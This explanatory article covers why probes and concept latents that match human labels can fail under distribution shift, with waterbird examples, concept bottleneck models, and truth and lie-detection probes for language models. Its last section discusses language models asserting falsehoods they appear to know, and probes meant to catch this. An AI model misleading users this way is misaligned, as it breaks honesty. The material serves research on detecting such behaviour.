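# Why Agreement with Concept Labels in Training Data Does Not Guarantee Agreement Under Distribution Shift

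## What agreement and tracking mean, with a worked example

Researchers often look inside a trained neural network for a variable that corresponds to a human concept, such as the presence of a bird in a photograph or the falsity of a sentence. To test the correspondence, they nearly always gather some inputs, have people judge whether the concept applies to each one, and score how closely the variable matches those judgements. A high score is real evidence, but only for inputs like the ones they gathered. A variable that follows something else that occurred with the concept in those inputs can get the same score, and the difference won't show until the two occur separately.

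### Latents, labels and scores

A *latent* is any variable that a model computes internally, such as the output of one neuron or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). A *concept label* is a human judgement of whether, or to what degree, a concept applies to an input. *Agreement* is how well a latent matches the concept labels on inputs from one stated distribution.

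The most common way to pair a latent with a concept is a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict the labels from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and that sum is the latent. Designers train a *concept bottleneck model* to predict a set of human-named concepts and then compute its final answer from them, so its latents are paired with concepts from the start. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. Someone names a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In all three cases, the latent's name is based on a particular set of inputs.

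Accuracy, F1 and AUROC recur in this literature. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the latent, cut at some threshold, gives the same answer as the label. A useless latent can have high accuracy when the concept is rare. For example, a latent that never fires is 99% accurate on a concept present in 1% of inputs. Its *F1* is zero, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's positives that are correct) and recall (the share of real positives that the latent catches). *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it stays the same if every score in a new dataset rises by the same amount, while accuracy at the old threshold may fall sharply.

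For quantities such as positions, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that does no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit. A given value has no fixed meaning, so Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's R-squared with a floor, the best score attainable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best attainable from the whole input. A score of 0.6 means little if the floor is 0.58, but a great deal if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.62.

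Let z(x) be the latent's yes-or-no output on an input x, c(x) the concept label, and P the distribution the inputs come from. Agreement on P is the probability that z(x) = c(x) for x drawn from P. The *divergence* D(P) is the probability that they differ. An ordinary held-out test estimates this one number. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, and the contract no longer applies when the distribution changes.

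That change is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs on which someone measured agreement and the inputs that come later. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it generally as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. But a photograph of a gull is still a photograph of a waterbird wherever it appears, so the shifts that make a latent stop agreeing with a concept are mostly narrower ones, in which the mix of inputs changes while each input keeps its label.

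*Tracking* is agreement that holds over a stated range of situations, so it is defined over a set of distributions, S, rather than a single one. The *worst-case divergence* is the largest D(Q) for any Q in S. S has to be specified, because if it contained every distribution, it would include one that puts all its weight on a single input the latent gets wrong, and any latent with even one error would have a worst-case divergence of 100%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) calls S an uncertainty set and similarly warns that very general choices can lead to models optimised for implausible worst cases. It uses a narrower set, all the mixtures of a few predefined groups. The largest divergence over those mixtures equals the divergence on the worst single group, because the divergence on a mixture is a weighted average of the group divergences and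 cannot exceed the largest of them.

### One thousand photographs

In this example, the training data is 1,000 photographs of birds and the concept is "waterbird". A water background is the *spurious correlate*, a feature that goes with the concept in the training data but is not part of it. Bird and background match in 950 photographs and conflict in 50.

| | Water background | Land background |
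|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| Landbird | 25 | 475 |

Latent A responds to the bird, with a random error rate of 5% in each of the four cells. Latent B responds only to the background. A therefore gets about 50 photographs wrong, scattered through the whole set, while B gets exactly 50 wrong, all in the two small cells. Both are 95% accurate, and other common metrics do not distinguish them either. Each has an AUROC and F1 of 0.95, and an R-squared of 0.80 when the answers are coded as 0 and 1.

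Now keep the latents as they are and change the mix of photographs.

| Evaluation set | Share of conflict cases | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced (all cells equal) | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Correlation reversed | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Conflict cases only | 100% | 95% | 0% |

A's column is constant because its errors don't depend on the cell. B's agreement is one minus the share of *conflict cases*, the inputs on which the concept and its spurious correlate give different answers. B's R-squared drops further than its accuracy, from 0.80 to −1 on the balanced set and −2.8 on the reversed one. If S is the set of all mixtures of these four cells, A's worst-case divergence is 5% and B's is 100%. Only A tracks the concept over S, even though A and B have the same values in the first row.

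Real latents tend to lie between A and B. Sagawa and colleagues built a very similar dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of each kind had the matching background in training. A standard image classifier scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

Two well-known papers from 2020 make the general point. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons at the top left or bottom right, and moons are also smaller. Shape, white-pixel count and location all solve the task, so ordinary tests can't be used to tell which of them a network uses. The network they trained had learned location.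 D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with equivalent held-out performance. They found that even the arbitrary choice of random seed could determine how a model behaved on new kinds of data, in applications from medical imaging to language processing.

Interpretability tools have the same problem. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's output was reliable. Design choices such as how to combine activations across words had little visible effect on the original distribution but strongly affected performance on new ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

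### Three ways for the inputs to change

The balanced and reversed rows of the table come from reweighting cells that already contained photographs in the original set, so they include no new kinds of photograph. *Correlation removal* is a shift of this type. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious correlation as an attribute that is much more probable given the class in training, but no more probable in the test data.

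In a *novel combination*, examples appear in a cell that was empty in training. Suppose the 1,000 photographs had contained no waterbirds on land, and some appeared later. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute generalization. In their notation, the attribute's training probability is zero and its test probability is positive. Reweighting cannot produce this shift, since zero times any weight is zero.

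An *adversarial input* is a single point that someone finds by starting from a photograph latent A gets right and searching for a small pixel change that flips A's answer. Geirhos and colleagues note that changes too small to see can completely derail a network's predictions. The resulting image may belong to any of the four cells, including the largest, but its probability is negligible under every mixture of them, so A's flat 95% gives no assurance about it.

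For correlation removal, a finer analysis of the training data would reveal nearly everything. Sorting the photographs by cell shows that A is right on 47 or 48 of the 50 conflict cases and B on none. This works only if someone thought to label the background and the model did not train on the photographs being analyzed. The Waterbirds classifier of Sagawa and colleagues was 100% accurate on every cell of its training set, so breaking down the training images by cell would have revealed no fault, even though the model failed on 40% of its worst cell in the test.

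For a novel combination, counting shows that the cell is empty, but not what the latent will do there. Empty cells are normal when there are many attributes, since twenty yes-or-no attributes make over a million cells. Sorting by cell doesn't reveal adversarial failures, because they depend on the function the network computes, and finding them requires a search using the model itself. The data contain at most a hint of these failures, such as the predictive high-frequency patterns in images that Geirhos and colleagues mention, which are almost invisible to people.

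The four-cell picture also has a weakness, because it treats each cell as uniform. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that when the mix of species changed inside a minority cell of Waterbirds, most existing methods for protecting the worst group lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. A score for one cell still measures agreement on only one distribution.

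### The limit on sampling

A breakdown by cell is only useful if the test set has examples in each cell. Suppose that conflict cases have a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%. The chance that 1,000 independent test items include no conflict cases is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 50,000 for the expected number to reach the 50 that made the comparison above easy.

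With so few conflict cases, B's agreement is 99.9% and A's is still 95%, so a researcher who keeps the latent with the higher score now keeps the wrong one, B. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, which they call structural, where the correlate is so predictive in training that the best-scoring predictor has to use it.

If conflict cases have probability zero under P, they lie outside the *support* of P, the set of inputs to which P gives non-zero probability. Two latents that differ only outside the support receive identical scores on every test set drawn from P, however large.

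A *stress test* is an evaluation set whose inputs are chosen to separate the concept from features that usually accompany it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs. A stratified test reports performance separately for each value of some feature, as in the sort by cell. A shifted test draws its items from a different distribution. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and measures how the output changes. It often uses *counterfactual pairs*, which are two inputs that differ only in the concept or only in something other than the concept. For example, a pair might show the same gull in front of the sea and in front of a forest. Latent B's output changes on every such pair, while latent A's changes only because of its 5% noise. The designer can make these pairs even if P would never produce them, but only if someone already suspects that the background matters.

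### Where the fault can lie

When agreement falls after a shift, the cause may be a *readout failure*, in which the model still encodes the concept but the probe reads the wrong direction, or a *representation failure*, in which the model no longer encodes the concept in recoverable form. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers, one equal to latent A and the other to latent B. On the original photographs, a probe can predict the labels equally well from either number. If it learns to use B's number, its agreement drops to 50% on the balanced set, although the activations still contain A's number. This is a readout failure, and retraining the probe on balanced photographs restores agreement to 95%. If the activations contain only B's number, this is a representation failure, and the same retraining leaves agreement at 50%.

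Retraining the probe can distinguish the two failures only if the correlate carries no information about the concept in the new data. On the reversed set, a model that represents only the background would seem to recover completely, because the new probe would learn to predict "waterbird" from a land background and score 95%.

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, ran a version of this test on Pi0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They compared three linear probes for the position of the object the robot was handling. They fitted and tested the first on familiar scenes, fitted the second on familiar scenes but tested it on scenes with changes such as different lighting or camera angles, and fitted and tested the third on the changed scenes. The second probe was the worst of the three in 92.9% of comparisons,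 with a median R-squared of −1.32 or −3.33 depending on the layer, far worse than guessing the mean. Refitting on the changed scenes recovered much of the loss, which points to a problem with the readout. But for the position of the arm's tip, an easier target, the refitted probes still performed below the level reached on familiar scenes.

A classifier's own final layer can fail in the same way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on bird images with no conflict cases. It scored 38.4% on its worst cell, but about 94% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognize the birds. They did not recover high accuracy on one set of composite images, where a handwritten digit, a very easy feature, predicted the label perfectly and the concept, car or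 truck, was much harder to learn. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that standard training learns the concept's features in such cases only if they predict the label with much less noise than the spurious features do.

Both failures can also occur when the inputs stay fixed but the model keeps training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes one training objective after which even retrained probes lost accuracy, so the information was gone. In another setting, old probes stopped working, but a linear map plus an offset, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases.

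A refitted probe is weaker evidence than it looks, whether it succeeds or fails. Success shows that the concept is recoverable, but not that the model relies on it. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe can be accurate while ignoring structure that governs the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The paper also notes that a linear probe can miss a factor that the model represents linearly, if the model packs many factors into few dimensions.

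A probe's score can also fall because the new inputs carry less information about the concept, even when nothing is wrong with the probe or the model. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, which required inferring how much the true effects varied from study to study, and then moved them to data where measurement noise swamped that variation. The R-squared of a probe for the total precision of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling, the best R-squared any predictor could reach from the full input, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%, so its lower R-squared is not evidence of a damaged representation.

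## Concept models for bird images when the background changes

Designers train a concept bottleneck model on its concepts from the start, so we might expect its latents to hold up better than a probe's when the data change. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on pictures of birds in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. *Concept accuracy* is the agreement between the predicted attributes and the concept labels, and *task accuracy* is the share of birds whose species the model gets right. Either score can change without the other, and much of the later work depends on the distinction between them.

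### TravelingBirds

The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. To create a shift, they built a variant called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a scene from a separate collection. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen category of place, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the categories so that no species kept its training background, and the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

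| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network predicts species directly from the image. The joint bottleneck learns to predict concepts and species together, the sequential bottleneck trains its species classifier on predicted concepts, and the independent bottleneck trains it on the true concept labels. The CUB columns show results for ordinary photographs, so they are only a rough baseline. The rise in error includes any effect of the cutting and pasting as well as the effect of the new backgrounds.

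The bottleneck clearly helped with the task, although it still got almost half the species wrong. Concept error roughly doubled to 7%, which with 112 attributes means about eight mistakes per bird instead of about four. Most of the labels are also "no", which makes any error rate look better than it is. On ordinary photographs, the bottlenecks had a 3% error and an average F1 of 0.92, while linear probes on the standard network had a 9% error and an F1 of only 0.77.

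Koh and colleagues attribute the benefit to species sharing concepts. In training, one kind of background perfectly predicts each species. But many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many kinds of background, and no single kind predicts them well.

Sharing makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. Each place went with one species, and each species had one fixed set of concept labels because Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy annotations of individual images with a majority vote. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got that label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that this vote, which later work on CUB has kept, introduces artifacts of its own. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labeled black-winged, so a network can only match the label by inferring it from something else.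 In TravelingBirds, a latent that only recognized places could have matched all 112 labels on every training image.

The trained latents had an error of 7% after the shuffle, which suggests that they responded mostly to the bird and partly to the background. The reported error and F1 figures imply that roughly a fifth of the species share a given concept. For such a concept, a latent that responded only to the background would be wrong on about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the shuffled images.

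Koh and colleagues did not claim any general protection. They wrote that robustness depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift.

### Which stage failed

A fall in task accuracy could come from the concept predictor or from the classifier that uses its scores. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) separate these cases by what a shift should do to the concept scores. Blur or noise should not change the distribution of the scores, so if the distribution changes, the concept predictor has failed. Replacing a lake with a forest should change the scores for "lake" and "forest" but not the answer "duck". If the scores are right but the answer changes, the classifier has failed. A third possibility is that the concept list is incomplete, so that no classifier restricted to those concepts could give consistent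 answers before and after the shift.

Whether a new background changes the true concepts depends on the concept list. It can change them if the list includes "lake". The concepts in TravelingBirds all describe the bird, so none of them changed when the backgrounds were replaced, and the extra concept errors are failures of the concept predictor. The relation between the true concepts and the species didn't change either, so the extra species errors must have come from mistakes in the predicted concepts. Apparently a few more wrong attributes per bird are enough to make the model pick the wrong species among 200 similar ones.

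One weakness of this scheme is that it compares distributions of scores, not scores on individual images. The shuffle in TravelingBirds reuses the same places in about the same proportions. A latent that depended only on the background would therefore have almost the same distribution of scores before and after the shuffle, even though it would be wrong about a third of the time on the concept in the example above. Detecting this error requires concept labels for the new images.

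Refitting a probe on the TravelingBirds test set wouldn't settle it either, for the same reason as on the reversed set of waterbirds. Each species again has its own place in the background, so the place still predicts the concept.

Choi and colleagues also found that when high-level content such as the background changed, classifiers with a concept bottleneck lost more accuracy than classifiers that used the features of the same large pretrained model directly. The advantage of about 14 points that Koh and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of bottlenecks. The two results are compatible because Koh and colleagues used a different baseline, a network trained end to end on the spurious backgrounds.

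### Correcting concepts by hand

A bottleneck is useful partly because a person can correct it. If the model misses a bird's yellow breast, an expert can set that concept to "yes" and the classifier recomputes the species. This is called a *concept intervention*. It also helps diagnose errors, because any that remain after every concept is corrected come from the classifier.

Replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones does not always reduce its error, even without distribution shift. Koh and colleagues found this on knee X-rays, where the replacement slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with too little weight on concept accuracy. The classifier had come to depend on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

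*Leakage* is information about the task that reaches the classifier, through the bottleneck or around it, but isn't part of the concept meant to carry it. Designers often allow it on purpose. If a concept list includes bill shape but not wing colour, some species will be impossible to tell apart from the concepts alone, and a bypass can supply the missing information. A *concept embedding model* (CEM), for instance, represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. It computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector from the image and mixes them according to the predicted probability of the concept.

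Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, showed how this makes corrections less effective on shifted inputs. Correcting a concept in a CEM selects the right one of the two vectors, but that vector is still computed from the image. If the image is noisy, the vector may be unlike any the classifier was trained on, even after an expert has corrected every concept. They call this *leakage poisoning*. In their tests, fully corrected CEMs were significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. A plain bottleneck with one number per concept didn't have this problem. Each correction replaces the number with a constant, so once every concept is corrected, no information from the noisy image reaches the classifier.

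Their own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the bypass for familiar images and close it for strange ones. For each concept it learns a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector, the same for all images. To each of these it adds a residual computed from the image:

vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The model keeps about 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. The model then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does, and an expert's correction again selects one of them. During training, an extra loss term rewards correct task predictions from the fixed vectors alone, and the model randomly drops residuals so that the classifier learns to predict without them.

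The gate relies on concept predictions becoming uncertain when inputs are unfamiliar. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this with noisy inputs. A changed background is harder in principle, because a latent that has partly learned to represent the background may give a confident but wrong prediction, and the gate would then stay open.

In their noise tests on a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, MixCEM identified the species in 74.5% of clean images and CEM in 74.4%. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM did better than CEM, but both lost most of their accuracy, falling to 29.7% and 24.1%.

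They also trained models on TravelingBirds and measured task accuracy on images with the training backgrounds and on images with new ones. With the short concept list, MixCEM beat the leading alternatives on both sets, with and without corrections. On the new backgrounds, with every concept corrected, MixCEM was over ten points ahead of IntCEM, a CEM variant trained specifically to respond to interventions.

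However, with the full list of 112 concepts and no corrections, a model called ProbCBM, which also builds on fixed vectors shared by all images, did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that such vectors block information unrelated to the concepts, which forces the model to use the same representation whether or not the usual background is present. This restriction hurts performance when the concepts aren't enough for the task. On clean CUB images with the short list, ProbCBM scored 60.6%, about 14 points below MixCEM.

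Despite its advantage in task accuracy, MixCEM had a slightly lower mean concept AUROC than CEM on ordinary images with the short list (0.872 versus 0.894). MixCEM mainly changes how much information the classifier receives beyond the concepts.

### Coloured digits

It is easier to see what an intervention repairs in a much simpler dataset. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) used images of handwritten digits, with the digit and its colour as concepts. The task was to predict whether the digit was odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but in the test all the even digits were green.

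Most bottlenecks connect every concept to the task. The model in this paper, C2BM, arranges its variables in a causal graph and predicts each from its parents. An algorithm derives candidate connections from correlations in the data, and a language model with access to background documents then filters them. The language model removed a connection between colour and parity that the algorithm had proposed.

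All the models, including C2BM, still failed on the reversed colours because their encoders (the networks that turn the image into internal variables) had learned the correlation. The models differed only when De Felice and colleagues supplied true concept values. Supplying the colour made no difference to any model, but supplying the digit raised C2BM's parity accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement among the models.

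The digit determines its parity, so this intervention gives the classifier all the information it needs. The 90% therefore means that C2BM's upper stage had learned roughly the right rule, while the other models still linked colour to parity. It isn't evidence that C2BM recognizes digits any better in unfamiliar colours, and the better rule would not have helped if a person hadn't named the digit.

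Leakage may also explain the missing 10%. C2BM calculates the weights in its rules from the encoder's output for each image, and De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that this output can go out of distribution and push the later stages out of distribution too.

### Removing a concept

A developer can delete a concept instead of correcting it. If a classifier for beds relies on the concept "cat" because most beds in its training images had cats on them, setting the contribution of "cat" to zero should remove the shortcut. How well this works depends on what else the classifier has learned to use.

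*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers built on the same concepts. A pretrained vision-language model scores each concept by how similar the image is to the concept's name. The first classifier takes a weighted sum of a few scores. The second, HCBM, fits an ensemble of decision trees and breaks it down into a sum of curves, one per concept, so a score can have no effect up to some threshold and a large effect above it.

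Their worked example shows why the shape of the curve matters. The correct output is zero while a relevant score, g1, is below 0.5, and 10 × (g1 − 0.5) above that. A straight line in g1 explains only 80% of the variance. A second score, g2, has no effect of its own but repeats information about g1, because it equals 1 − 2 × g1 when g1 is below 0.5 and zero above that. Apart from noise, the sum 10 × g1 + 5 × g2 − 5 fits the output exactly. A linear classifier will therefore give the irrelevant g2 a large weight, since it can't fit the bend with g1 alone. HCBM instead fits a curve to g1 and keeps g2's contribution close to zero.

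The "cat" test uses five classes from MetaShift, a dataset of photographs grouped by the objects that appear together. Most training photos of beds included cats, while the test photos of beds included dogs. The linear model initially recognized 78% of the test beds, and HCBM recognized 87%. After Bénard and colleagues set the spurious concept to zero, without retraining, the linear model recognized none of them and HCBM still recognized 82%. This was the most extreme of six such shifts. Across all six, average task accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for HCBM. The linear model lost no accuracy in one shift, and the two models lost about the same amount in another.

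The pruning changed no concept predictor, so the contrast comes from the layer above the concepts. Two models can have nearly equal task accuracy but depend on one concept to very different degrees. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied fully on the shortcut, but the zero alone doesn't prove this, because the model had correctly classified 78% of the beds in photographs that featured dogs. Perhaps the "cat" score stays fairly high for dogs, which would be a fault in the concept, or perhaps the other concepts carried evidence for "bed", and deleting one large term lowered every bed's total so much that another class always scored higher.

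A theorem for HCBM guarantees that irrelevant concepts drop out under certain conditions. But a concept is relevant in the theorem's sense if it adds information about the class in the training distribution. If cats tend to appear with beds in that distribution, "cat" can be relevant, so the theorem does not protect against spurious correlates.

The results on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water described earlier, bear this out. HCBM selected "duck-like body" and "gull-like body", but also "harbor", "lake" and "sea". Zeroing the background concepts without retraining raised HCBM's accuracy on landbirds over water from 58.0% to 97.7%, but lowered it on waterbirds over water from 89.3% to 36.1%. The classifier had mostly shifted towards answering "landbird", which supports the second explanation for the missing beds. (For the linear model, Bénard and colleagues report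 0% on both conflict cells and 100% on both matching cells after the same deletion. They call this a trivial predictor, but it is the pattern of a perfect background detector, so those figures need caution.)

Retraining the classifier on the bird concepts alone worked better:

| Test images | Linear, original | Linear, bird concepts only | HCBM, original | HCBM, bird concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
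| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water | 61.2% | 74.5% | 58.0% | 68.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 88.3% | 77.3% | 89.3% | 82.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 22.1% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.3% |

Both models improved on both kinds of conflict case, but the retrained HCBM was still twice as accurate on waterbirds over water as on waterbirds over land, and the linear model showed a similar gap. Neither classifier had any background concepts left. If the bird scores depended only on the bird, and the two groups contained similar birds, accuracy would be about the same on either background. The most likely explanation is that the scores change with the scene, for example because the vision-language model gives a body a lower "gull-like" score in front of trees. The model computes similarity from the whole image, whatever the concept's name. No choice of classifier or concept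 list can fully correct scores that depend on the background.

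## Probes for truth and deception in language models

A truth probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build such probes because language models sometimes assert falsehoods even though they seem to have the correct information, and the activations might reveal this when the output does not. Text also makes it easy to test probes precisely, because an experimenter can negate a sentence, misspell it or change its subject and know in advance whether the label should change.

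To train the probe, the experimenter collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one *token* (a word or part of a word). The usual choice is the last token, because the activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can depend on the whole sentence. The probe takes the saved activations as its only input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring the scores closer to the labels, while the language model stays fixed.

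### The negation test

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described an early probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their probe was a small neural network, and their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check whether it had learned something more general than one topic's vocabulary. Its accuracy on the sixth topic was well above chance.

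In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The original datasets contained few negations.

| Test statements | Training data | Accuracy across three layers |
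|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated facts | Other topics, no added negations | 37–41% |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, no added negations | 43–56% |
| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated facts | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so chance accuracy was about 50%. The probes scored below that in five of the six tests where no negated examples had been added to the training data. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so it would be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original. It would score about 18% on the negated facts, while a probe that handled negation perfectly would score about 82%. The actual scores were between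 these figures. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that tracks truth in the training sentences but not in even slightly different ones. Adding negated examples from a second topic helped less than one might expect, even though this larger training set also included the positive version of every test statement.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write statements about facts the models had almost certainly learned, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They could then examine specific spurious correlates of truth. One candidate is how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" often appear together in text, so association predicts truth in "Beijing is in China" and falsehood in "Beijing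 is not in China". Another is how probable the text is. Under LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

To test the second candidate, probability, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes classified the Spanish translations well, because truth and probability are strongly correlated in that dataset (0.95). They did worse than chance on datasets where the two were negatively correlated. Probability alone therefore cannot explain probes that succeed on both kinds of dataset.

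They addressed this by training probes on statements together with their opposites. In the combined set of city statements and negations, association goes with truth in one half and with falsehood in the other, so a probe gains little by relying on it. Balancing the photographs of waterbirds follows the same logic. Generalization improved, mostly on other negated statements. It also improved when they combined "larger than" with "smaller than", although the test datasets did not resemble number comparisons. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on those comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

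This is good evidence for some shared representation of truth, at least in larger models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers one reason why training might produce it. True statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so a model that separates the two can better predict later text. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

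Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from similar properties, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", using simple, uncontroversial statements. All three labels would agree on nearly every sentence in their data.

Whether a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on the same city statements and tested them on the negations. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By layer 8 the same probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements, so an in-domain test would not have revealed the failure. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both ordinary and negated statements. This is because the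 balance between two truth-related directions changes across layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that negation does not affect accounted for about 9%. By layer 12 the two were equal at about 33%, and in later layers the second dominated.

Probing early layers can't have caused the original failure, however, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their model, training sentences and type of probe differed from those of Poulis and colleagues, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

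### Equal accuracy, different directions

Marks and Tegmark also compared ways of fitting a linear probe. The simplest, mass-mean probing, takes as its direction the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression instead finds the direction that best separates the training examples. If truth and some irrelevant feature lie along directions that aren't at right angles, logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to reduce interference from the irrelevant feature. The tilted direction separates the training data better but no longer represents truth.

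To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they added that direction to the model's activations on false statements and measured whether the model then labeled the statements true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. They trained probes on the city statements and tested the resulting directions on Spanish translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for mass-mean probing, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

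Two probes can thus agree with the labels almost equally well but relate very differently to the model's behaviour. The intervention is also an imperfect guide, since a mass-mean direction from the text without factual claims had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model but classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this reflects the strong link between truth and probability in the Spanish translations.

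### From facts to sycophancy

Negation changes the form of a statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, changed the kind of truth at stake. They assembled five datasets:

- definitional truth ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical truth ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical truth, such as valid and invalid inferences
- fictional truth ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
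- ethical truth, meaning whether an action is generally recognized as wrong

A language model wrote the claims and several kinds of false versions for every set except the ethical one. Some false versions inserted "not", while others changed a number or used the wrong name, so no single word marked a claim as false.

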